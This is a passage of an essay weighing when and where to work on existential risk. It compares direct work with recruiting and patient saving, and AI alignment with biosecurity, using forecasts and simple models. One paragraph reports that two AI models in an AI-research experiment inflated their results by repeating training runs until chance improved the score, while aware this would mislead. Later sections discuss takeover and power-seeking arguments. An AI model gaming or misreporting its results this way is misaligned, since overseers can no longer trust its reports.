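The inductive argument is also limited because later knowledge helps only if people acquire it before the decisive event. Shlegeris agreed that influence was probably still rising, and expected the year someone builds the first superintelligence to matter more than 2020 did. But he thought the rise couldn't continue indefinitely, because humanity can have a very long future only if extinction risk eventually falls close to zero. The peak could come this century. If it does, anything people learn in the 2200s will come too late to help, and the argument supports waiting only until shortly before the peak.

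### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill, who had earlier been sceptical of the hypothesis, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in a February 2025 interview, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines." He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of very rapid technological change soon afterwards. According to the organisation's summary of the interview, he now believes humanity is entering one of its most critical periods ever.

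MacAskill explained the change by contrasting the outside view with the inside view. People taking the outside view expect long-run trends to continue and doubt that their own time is special. People taking the inside view study how a particular process works and accept what its trends imply. Early in 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see that the world was about to change dramatically. Since 2017 he had been informally tracking which view predicted events better. He thought the inside view had done better on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI, and that a certain group of people who used it "just has consistently had the right answer".

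Another reason was the quality of the evidence about AI. "We are just in this radically different position epistemically compared to 2017," he said. Researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research. Finally, AI was growing from a tiny fraction of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. This made it likely that the next five to ten years would bring more progress towards AGI than any other decade.

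These reasons bear mainly on the base-rate argument. MacAskill called the hypothesis fishy because a surprising conclusion may come from bad reasoning, and a good record of predicting technological change makes that less likely. But he said he wished he had kept score more formally, and predicting the price of solar panels is very different from predicting which century will decide the fate of the galaxy. He said little in this part of the interview about the inductive argument. Someone could accept everything he said about AI and still think that people in 2035, with better knowledge and AI advisers, will be able to do more good than people now.

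### Evidence from AI in 2026

MacAskill complained in his chapter that the case for a hinge generally did not rest on data or extrapolated trends, but much of it now does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*, this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, a more than thousandfold increase.

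The lock-in view depends especially on whether AI can speed up AI research, which METR examined at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible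 interpretations.

Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. Early in 2026, one of Anthropic's best models scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%.

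AI has made much less progress at inventing new methods for AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips. The group asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training.

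Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they recognised this would be misleading. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models do far better than models a year earlier would have.

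Other tests show a similar pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

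A computer can check the answer to a mathematical problem, so a model can make many attempts in training and learn which ones succeed. Nobody can check so quickly whether a research direction is promising. The scores in mathematics therefore show that AI can solve very hard problems, but they are weaker evidence that it will soon run a research programme without people. Still, the lock-in view doesn't require full automation next year. People alive now will be there if AI that can transform civilisation arrives at any time in the next few decades, and the evidence that it will is much stronger than when MacAskill wrote his chapter.

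However, it is mostly evidence that the present is pivotal. Influence also requires people to know what to do and be able to do it, and rapid progress gives them less time to find out. A probability far above MacAskill's old 0.1–1% is reasonable for the claim that this is one of the most influential periods in history. It is much less certain whether this year is more influential than one five or ten years from now, and that comparison matters when choosing between direct work and recruiting and saving.

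### Times and causes

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good that a unit of resources would do if someone spent it directly on the best cause available then. The hypothesis is that this value is higher now than at almost any other time. It doesn't specify which cause is best now.

If a unit of resources does 100 units of good when spent on alignment today, 60 when spent on biosecurity today, and at most 10 when spent on any cause in later centuries, then the present is the most influential time from now on. This would still be true, by the same margin, if the figures for alignment and biosecurity were swapped.

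A person's reasons for believing the hypothesis can favour a cause. Someone who believes it because AI could lock in values has a reason to consider work on AI, and someone who believes it because of engineered pathogens has a reason to consider biosecurity. But these beliefs about particular dangers would favour the same work if some century in the distant future turned out to be even more influential.

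Someone who believes that AI will make this period decisive could still choose among several kinds of work. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that aligning AI systems would not be enough preparation. They also worry about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that use AI to hold power, races to seize resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral concern. After changing his mind about the hinge-of-history hypothesis, MacAskill took up these neglected problems instead of alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that he chose them because early theoretical work on misaligned AI had been far more influential than he expected, so similar work on other problems might be too, and because the research suited someone trained in philosophy.

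## Working on the risks now, or building capacity for later

If the present is unusually influential, as the hinge-of-history hypothesis claims, that is a reason to work on the risks now instead of building up people, money or knowledge for later. Alignment research and technical biosecurity are both direct work on the risks, so the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Community building is an investment in later work, and macrostrategy mostly is too, since it produces knowledge for later decisions. Grantmaking can be direct work or investment, depending on when the money goes out and what it pays for.

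### When recruiting beats direct work

Suppose someone can spend the next year either doing alignment research or recruiting other people to do it. Let m be the number of years of direct work that the year of recruiting eventually produces, and let λ be the value of a year of that later work as a fraction of the value of a year's work now. Recruiting does more good if

> mλ > 1

When m is 1.5, the choice depends on λ. If later work is worth half as much as work now, λ is 0.5 and mλ is 0.75, so the person should do the research. If λ is 0.8, mλ is 1.2 and recruiting is better. The two options are equally good when λ is two thirds. V doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies both sides, as it did in the comparison of alignment with biosecurity.

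If the hinge hypothesis is true, work done after the hinge is worth less than work done now, so λ, the value of later work relative to work now, is below 1. But someone who can recruit people to do ten times as much work later as they could do themselves now (m = 10) still does more good by recruiting than by working on the risks directly, unless λ is below 0.1.

The size of m depends heavily on what the recruits would have done otherwise. A recruiter might persuade three people to work on alignment for five years each, for a total of fifteen years. If each had a 90% chance of entering the field anyway, m is only 1.5. If the chance was 50%, m is 7.5, and recruiting is the better choice even when λ is 0.5.

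Later work can also be worth more than work now. Toby Ord argued this in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project. Ord wrote that people are nearsighted about distant dangers, so research done decades early may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour of early movement building might yield a hundred hours of later work. Taken at face value, these figures make mλ about 1,000. Ord recommended putting more effort into growth and strategy over the following decade and leaving more of the specialist research until afterwards.

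That advice relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two definitions differ, but the expected date has barely moved in twelve years. Researchers can now study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which weakens the argument from nearsightedness, and recruits now have less than half as long to bring in others.

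Ord also allowed for some early research, partly because a movement needs something concrete to gather around. A commenter on the essay argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, whereas talk about research attracts people who like to talk. A fair comparison with capacity building therefore has to count the people that good direct work recruits.

Recruiting can replace direct work only up to a point. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, calls it obvious that movement building can't always be better than direct work. If every recruit only recruited others, nobody would work on lowering the risks. Sempere (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, presents a model developed with the economist Philip Trammell. In it, a sufficiently patient movement eventually stops growing and keeps fixed shares of its members on direct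 work and on recruiting.

In the model, by contrast, almost all of the movement's money eventually goes to whichever activity is better at using money in place of people. If that activity is recruiting, the movement reaches what Sempere calls a "Ponzi-esque" state. The model leaves out work that lowers existential risk in the near term and research that makes later work more efficient, so it is little help in deciding how to divide people between alignment, biosecurity and macrostrategy today.

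### Evidence on recruiting

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* claims that many people now joining large AI safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining organisations that build the field. Its author works on the capacity-building team at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and so knows the evidence well but has a professional stake in the conclusion. The post bases its case on the multiplier effect, conversations with people in the field, and surveys the foundation ran in 2020 and 2023.

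The 2020 survey went to about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports what they thought had most increased the good they expected to do. When asked about their few largest influences, they gave about 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to conversations with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion platforms. University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to local groups, and those at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40–55%.

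Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts had over 100 times the impact of the rest. The actual differences were much smaller, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who expects to be an ordinary recruiter.

These results are useful for deciding where to recruit, but they don't give a value for m. The foundation invited people it already expected to do a lot of good, so the data are mainly success stories, with very little about people the same efforts put off. And a person who credits a university group with changing her career might have ended up in the same job a year later without it. Only a comparison with similar people whom nobody recruited could show how often that happens.

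Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age. A 16-year-old who hears about AI safety today won't finish a first degree until about 2032.

Another difficulty is that several organisations can claim the same recruit. In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours found that 61% of respondents considered it the strongest influence on their careers, but 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their plans. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compares this overlap to a mistake at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate teams estimated deaths from different diseases and counted some deaths two or three times.

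However, overlapping claims can all be true. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* discusses how community organisations should measure their impact when others contributed to the same result, and warns against careless claims about the movement's collective impact. Suppose a student reads a career guide, wins a place on a fellowship and becomes a safety researcher. If either the guide or the fellowship had been missing, she would have gone into banking. The guide's staff and the fellowship's staff each spend eight months on her, and she does a year of research.

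If the fellowship is going ahead regardless, the guide's staff turn eight months of their time into twelve months of research, so their m is 1.5. The same is true of the fellowship's staff if the guide is going ahead. But together the two staffs spend sixteen months to get twelve months of research, an m of 0.75, and would have produced more by doing the research themselves. Someone deciding whether to take a job at one of these organisations can reasonably use the higher figure, but a foundation that pays for both should use the lower one.

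AI progress may reduce m further. In the LessWrong comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one user expected AI to surpass top human experts around 2028 and guessed that half of the people entering the field in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If those people contributed nothing, an m of 1.5 would fall to 0.75. Another commenter replied that very little of what safety workers achieve comes from their research, and that capacity building tends to attract very able people who are already using AI to improve their work. The first commenter's objection applies more strongly to programmes that train junior technical researchers than to those that recruit people into policy, communications or management.

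### Better grants

A grantmaker's contribution is roughly their budget multiplied by the percentage by which their grants outperform those of whoever would otherwise have the job. Someone who directs $20 million a year and makes it 10% more effective does as much good as a donor who gives an extra $2 million a year to grants of the original quality.

At Linch's price of $100 million per basis point, that $2 million would remove a fiftieth of a basis point of existential risk. The illustrative career in Taylor's formula removes that much in total, while the grantmaker would remove it every year. This result depends entirely on the 10%, which is invented. Coefficient Giving has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014, so making all of them just 1% better would have been worth $50 million, and making them 1% worse would have lost as much.

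Good judgement could matter a great deal. The estimates for technical AI safety ran from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, and if projects differ by anything like that much, moving money from a poor one to a good one could multiply its effect many times. But the estimates vary so widely mainly because nobody knows how much each project lowers the risk. A grantmaker wouldn't know either, and would rarely learn afterwards which choices had been right.

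Opinions also differ on the value of extra grant money. According to a comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, respondents valued three things about equally: giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million more, adding thirteen technical AI academics (about $620,000 each), and improving US AI policy by 5%. The commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought respondents greatly undervalued policy, since the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies.

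The hinge hypothesis has little bearing on whether to become a grantmaker, because someone who judges projects well can improve how a budget is spent at any time. It does matter for how the grantmaker uses the money. Funding an alignment team this year is direct work. Keeping the money in shares to give away in 2035 is investment, and so is funding a fellowship that trains researchers, even though that money is spent now.

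### Research that changes other people's choices

Macrostrategy does good by improving decisions, and MacAskill gives a simple example of how to value the improvement. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of choosing the right way to use some resources, where the right choice produces one unit of value and the wrong choice none. If new evidence would raise the chance to 80%, the expected value would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 units, so the person should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units for the evidence.

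One piece of research can inform many decisions. If 500 people are each about to commit a year to one of two causes, a finding that raises each person's chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 80% would add an expected 100 years of work to the better cause, more than most researchers could contribute directly.

But the example assumes that the wrong choice achieves nothing. If it is 90% as good as the right one, the finding adds only 0.02 units per person (0.2 × 0.1), and ten years of work in total. Macrostrategy is therefore most valuable when the options differ greatly and people can't yet tell which is better. This may well be true of the choice between alignment and pandemic defences, since the price ranges for both are very wide. A study that narrowed them could redirect hundreds of careers.

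A study meant to influence people's decisions would have to appear before they made up their minds. If half of them have already committed when it comes out, its value falls by half, and it falls again if some of the rest don't believe it. Ord similarly argues that changing direction, which he calls course setting, does more good the sooner it happens, because less effort has gone the wrong way. A macrostrategist who expects the main decisions about AI to come in 2028 should choose questions that can be answered in months, even if a ten-year project would produce better answers.

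### Saving for a century

Trammell has taken the case for investment furthest. He favours patient philanthropy, which means investing money for a long time, perhaps centuries, before giving it away. He made the argument in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). US shares have returned 7% a year over the past century, a rate at which money doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Like MacAskill, he expects later donors to know more and some later moment to be more pivotal than this one.

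Most people care much less about the distant future than about the present, and Trammell thinks patient donors can take advantage of this. A hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90% as much as owning it. A buyer willing to wait a century for the land can therefore get it for about a tenth of the full price.

A war or a government could destroy a fund before then, or its trustees could abandon its purpose. The recruiting condition also covers these dangers if m is the growth of the money and λ is the expected good a dollar will do later, relative to a dollar now.

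| Time invested at 5% a year | Growth (m) | Saving wins if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 10 years | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| 30 years | 4.3 | 0.23 |
| 100 years | 131 | 0.008 |

Over a century, a fund can grow so much that saving wins even if λ is tiny. Ord gives about a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than a hundred years away. If the fund were useful only in that case, and a dollar still removed as much risk as it does today, mλ would be 13 and saving would easily win. But a dollar will probably buy less safety in a much richer world. Suppose the price of lowering risk rises in line with the world economy, and the fund grows one percentage point a year faster than that. After a century, the fund can buy only 2.7 times as much risk reduction as it can today, so mλ is 0.27 and the donor should give now.

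The case for patient philanthropy therefore depends on how the price of reducing extinction risk by one basis point changes over time. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model or empirical finding about this. The argument is easier to test for global poverty, though it is disputed there too. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion directly to poor people, who could put it in an index fund and earn the same 7% that a philanthropist would. This objection doesn't carry over to extinction risk, because donations to reduce it have no comparable recipient who could invest the money instead.

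Sempere's model includes a version of the test based on annual rates. A movement should count as patient if

> δ < r − γη

where r is the return on investments and γ is the yearly growth in the productivity of labour. The number η measures how quickly direct work runs into diminishing returns, and is 1 if every doubling of the work adds the same value. The discount rate δ includes the yearly chance that something such as expropriation or an existential catastrophe makes the savings useless. With r at 5%, γ at 2% and η at 1, δ has to be below 3%. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, or 4.4% a year. If its arrival made savings useless, that alone would fail the test. With returns of 7%, the limit would be 5% and the movement could just afford to be patient.

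Trammell's view of the COVID-19 pandemic also suggests an exception for AI, since the effects of an AI takeover would be unusually long-lasting. Early in 2020 he thought patient donors should generally not spend on the pandemic, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments would pay to limit it anyway. He thought they should wait until they were rich enough to do more, or until a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects.

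*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies what happens when patient and impatient donors support the same cause. In the simplest cases, the patient donors give nothing at first and the impatient ones give nothing later. This division of labour suits a cause that will still exist in a century. But if impatient donors fail to prevent extinction, patient donors can't correct that later, so they have to check that others are paying for enough safety work now.

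Saving also competes with recruiting for people's time. Rob Wiblin introduced the 2020 interview by saying that, if Trammell was right, movement building and then earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) would look better than they had. Trammell later withdrew one of his arguments for earning to give because of his model with Sempere. In the long run, a patient movement that can hire outsiders is better off having its own members do direct work or recruit, because it will have plenty of money and relatively few people.

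### A pivotal century or a pivotal three years

Two people can agree that this century is the most important in history and still disagree about whether to recruit or do direct work now, because the choice depends partly on when the decisive moment comes. Suppose a recruiter spends this year persuading one person who would never otherwise have entered the field, and that person then trains for two years. If the decisive moment comes three years from now, the recruit will have contributed nothing, while someone who did direct work this year will have contributed a year of work. If it comes in ten years, the recruit will have contributed seven years of work, and if it comes in thirty, twenty-seven.

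Ord thinks that over a three-year period, most slow projects, such as founding a field, finishing a PhD or training students, achieve less than quicker ones. Over longer periods, slow projects can achieve far more. For example, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Most new organisations achieve far less.

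Someone who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can weight each possible date by its probability. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. His forecast gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If the chance were one in two, it would keep 50%. For a recruiting project with an m of 1.5 that takes equally long to have an effect, recruiting is better than direct work on Ord's forecast, but worse if the chance is one in two.

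The first result is easily reversed. Ord thinks direct work on AI safety is also worth more now because the field will be less neglected later. If that lowers the value of later work by another fifth, λ is 0.64, mλ is 0.96 and direct work is slightly better. Ord guesses that an option that would otherwise be a person's best, but takes five to ten years to produce results, is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. That fraction should be much lower for anyone who expects transformative AI within two or three years.

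People who expect AI soon often also argue that work aimed at early dates has more effect, because fewer people have prepared and the danger is greater. MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought. They compare how much good a person can do, which they call leverage, in worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They treat the leverage of each scenario separately from its likelihood.

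The leverage of work that prevents an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. MacAskill and Mia Taylor each estimated that value on a scale where a near-best future is 1.

| Full automation by the end of | Mia Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia Taylor and MacAskill both rate the 2035 scenario highest. They think a very fast transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize control, whereas a later one would be more likely to leave authoritarian governments in charge. V doesn't cancel here, because the work protects a different future in each scenario. On Mia Taylor's figures, a person should plan for 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one; on MacAskill's figures, the threshold is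 54%. They call many of the inputs guesses and say they could have ranked the scenarios differently on another day, so the thresholds are only illustrations.

They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately pass the threshold, and recommend that these people focus on the early dates. Funders probably don't pass it, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. By 2035 there would be time to train people and launch organisations, and perhaps to hire AI researchers at scale. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be 1.21 to 1.56 times as large after two years and 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten. Outreach to school and university students is also worth much less if the date is 2027.

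Forethought gives one reason to lean towards direct work when the timing is uncertain. A research team formed to deal with AI in 2027 will still exist if nothing decisive happens that year, and its members can move on to other problems. But a student recruited this year can't help in 2027 if that turns out to be when it matters. Some slow projects also have to start before the timing is clear. Building an AI safety community in China would take years, and would matter most if China had taken the lead by 2035 or 2045.

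## AI alignment compared with technical biosecurity

Someone who decides on direct work still has to choose which risk to work on. Longtermists usually rank AI and engineered pandemics highest, and estimates of how likely each is to cause a catastrophe can be quite close. But humanity may recover even from a catastrophe that kills many people, and longtermists consider a catastrophe far less bad if humanity recovers from it.

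### Catastrophe and permanent loss

The chance of an existential catastrophe is the product of two probabilities:

> P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(the loss is permanent, if there is a catastrophe)

The figures below are illustrative.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance the loss is permanent | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
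| Ratio | 1.7 | 20 | 33 |

AI is less than twice as likely as a pandemic to cause a catastrophe, but 33 times as likely to cause a permanent loss. The estimates of permanence differ so much because people who survive a pandemic can start to rebuild, while an AI that had taken control might stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions could fall short of extinction, because people live in widely scattered places and don't all depend equally on modern infrastructure. This applies to AI catastrophes too, but an AI could also end human control of the future without killing everyone.

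How much permanence matters depends on V. Suppose either catastrophe would kill a billion people, and a permanent one would also cost a future worth V. The expected loss from each risk is then

> P(catastrophe) × (1 billion + P(permanent) × V)

| V, in lives | Expected loss from AI ÷ expected loss from pandemics |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 10 billion | 9 |
| 100 billion | 25 |
| 1 trillion | 32 |
| 10¹⁴ | 33 |

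Concern for the far future can favour alignment over biosecurity because it gives more weight to the risk that is more likely to be permanent. Most of this effect comes from the first hundred billion future lives. Beyond that, increasing the value of the future barely changes the ratio of alignment's value to biosecurity's, which then depends on the estimates of how likely each catastrophe is to be permanent.

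Those figures are very uncertain. If a catastrophic pandemic had a 30% chance of causing a permanent loss, the ratio would fall from 33 to 3.3. It would also fall to 3.3 if an AI catastrophe had a 6% chance of causing one. In one online debate, a participant supposed that humanity would have a 90% chance of eventually flourishing after a global collapse, which would make the chance of permanent loss from a pandemic 10% and the ratio 10.

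The ratio also compares the sizes of the risks, while a career choice depends on how much one person can reduce them. Alignment is 33 times as valuable only if an extra worker would remove the same fraction of either risk. And the 3% is an average over all catastrophic pandemics. For example, a tenth of them might have a 30% chance of causing a permanent loss and the rest no chance. Preventing one of the worst tenth would then be worth ten times as much to a longtermist as preventing an average one, so a biosecurity engineer should concentrate on those.

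### Estimates from 2020 and 2022

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3%, so the AI figure is about three times as large. Both figures already account for whether a catastrophe would be permanent. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord described the changes in both risks since the book as mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and didn't think any had moved far.

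In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

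The table's AI forecasts come from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. Its pathogen forecasts come from that post and a companion post by the Institute and Bridget Williams.

| Risk by 2100 | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
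| All pathogens | Seven biorisk experts | not given | 1.01% |

Dividing the forecast probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives a rough check on the permanence figures. The superforecasters' forecasts give 18% for AI and just over 1% for engineered pathogens. They thought AI was 2.7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe and 38 times as likely to cause extinction, which is close to the pattern in the illustration. But the experts' extinction forecasts for AI and for pathogens differ only by a factor of three, as Ord's estimates do.

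Extinction is also narrower than permanent loss, because it excludes cases where people survive under an AI's rule or civilisation collapses and never recovers.

The experts and superforecasters disagree most about extinction, the question that matters most here. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, converted the tournament's forecasts of biological risk into annual rates. The experts' rate was 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times theirs for extinction. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

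Neither group has earned much trust on this question. Superforecasters built their reputation by predicting events a few months or years away. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on extinction. The organisers had also recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than most people in their field.

Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle. The tournament's organisers kept extinction by pathogens out of its discussions, in case someone wrote down a dangerous idea, and asked about it only in separate surveys. In public debates, a sceptic can ask for a plausible account of how a pandemic could kill everyone, but specialists who think they have one will decline to share it, so their silence is weak evidence that no such account exists.

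### Newer forecasts for AI

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For that paper, people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question, and their median was about 50%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

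The researchers' individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models were given the same question and their answers varied far less, with nine tenths between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement gives little reason for confidence in the 10% figure, because the models learned from much of the same writing.

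Discussion doesn't reliably lead people to agree either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics to work out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. By the sceptics' estimate, AI would be only slightly more dangerous than the pandemic in the illustration, which has a 0.09% chance of causing permanent loss.

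The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Slow progress means AI is still only a capable assistant by then. Rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

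| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Todd found that most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress, which is a reason to take the rapid scenario seriously.

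However, these forecasts cover catastrophes, so a longtermist still needs to estimate how many would be permanent. Participants also disagreed about what to count as an AI catastrophe. Some found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI because they thought it was becoming so involved in every danger. Others considered war and pandemics large risks in their own right.

Some similar-sounding figures refer to much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, so these judgments are weak evidence about threats to humanity's survival.

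### Newer forecasts for AI-enabled pandemics

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its writers ask AI leaders about their biggest private fear, almost all name a pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. They worry that AI could help someone make one before governments can detect and contain it. Axios calls this plausible but unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3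 model had reached it by April 2025.

The non-profit Active Site then ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. It gave 153 of them eight weeks to complete a set of basic biology tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

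Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after they learned the results. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. Learning the result lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of these estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

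The two studies are hard to reconcile. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast in the earlier study implied that the risk would rise to about 1.5% once AI passed the virology test. But Parry and colleagues found a median estimate of 0.3% in a survey several months after AI had passed it. Perhaps AI that can answer questions about laboratory work helps novices less than people had assumed. The trial is the better evidence on this, but the models it tested are now more than a year old, and the forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if newer models provided a fivefold benefit.

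A steady risk of 0.3% a year would mean about a 20% chance of at least one such outbreak by 2100. But COVID-19 killed more than 25 million people and left humanity's long-term potential intact, so an outbreak that kills 100,000 is far from an existential catastrophe. No recent forecast of this kind covers the worst pandemics, and the tournament's 2022 figures are still the best available for those.

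### The case against high AI risk

David Thorstad, who argued that constant extinction risk would make the future less valuable, also doubts that AI is as dangerous as many longtermists think. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the argument that AI systems with a wide range of goals will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. The argument starts from the observation that resources, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal.

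Thorstad replies that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it, and may pursue some power without trying to take over the world. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A high estimate of AI risk requires that AI systems probably won't have such scruples, even when getting what they want would permanently disempower humanity.

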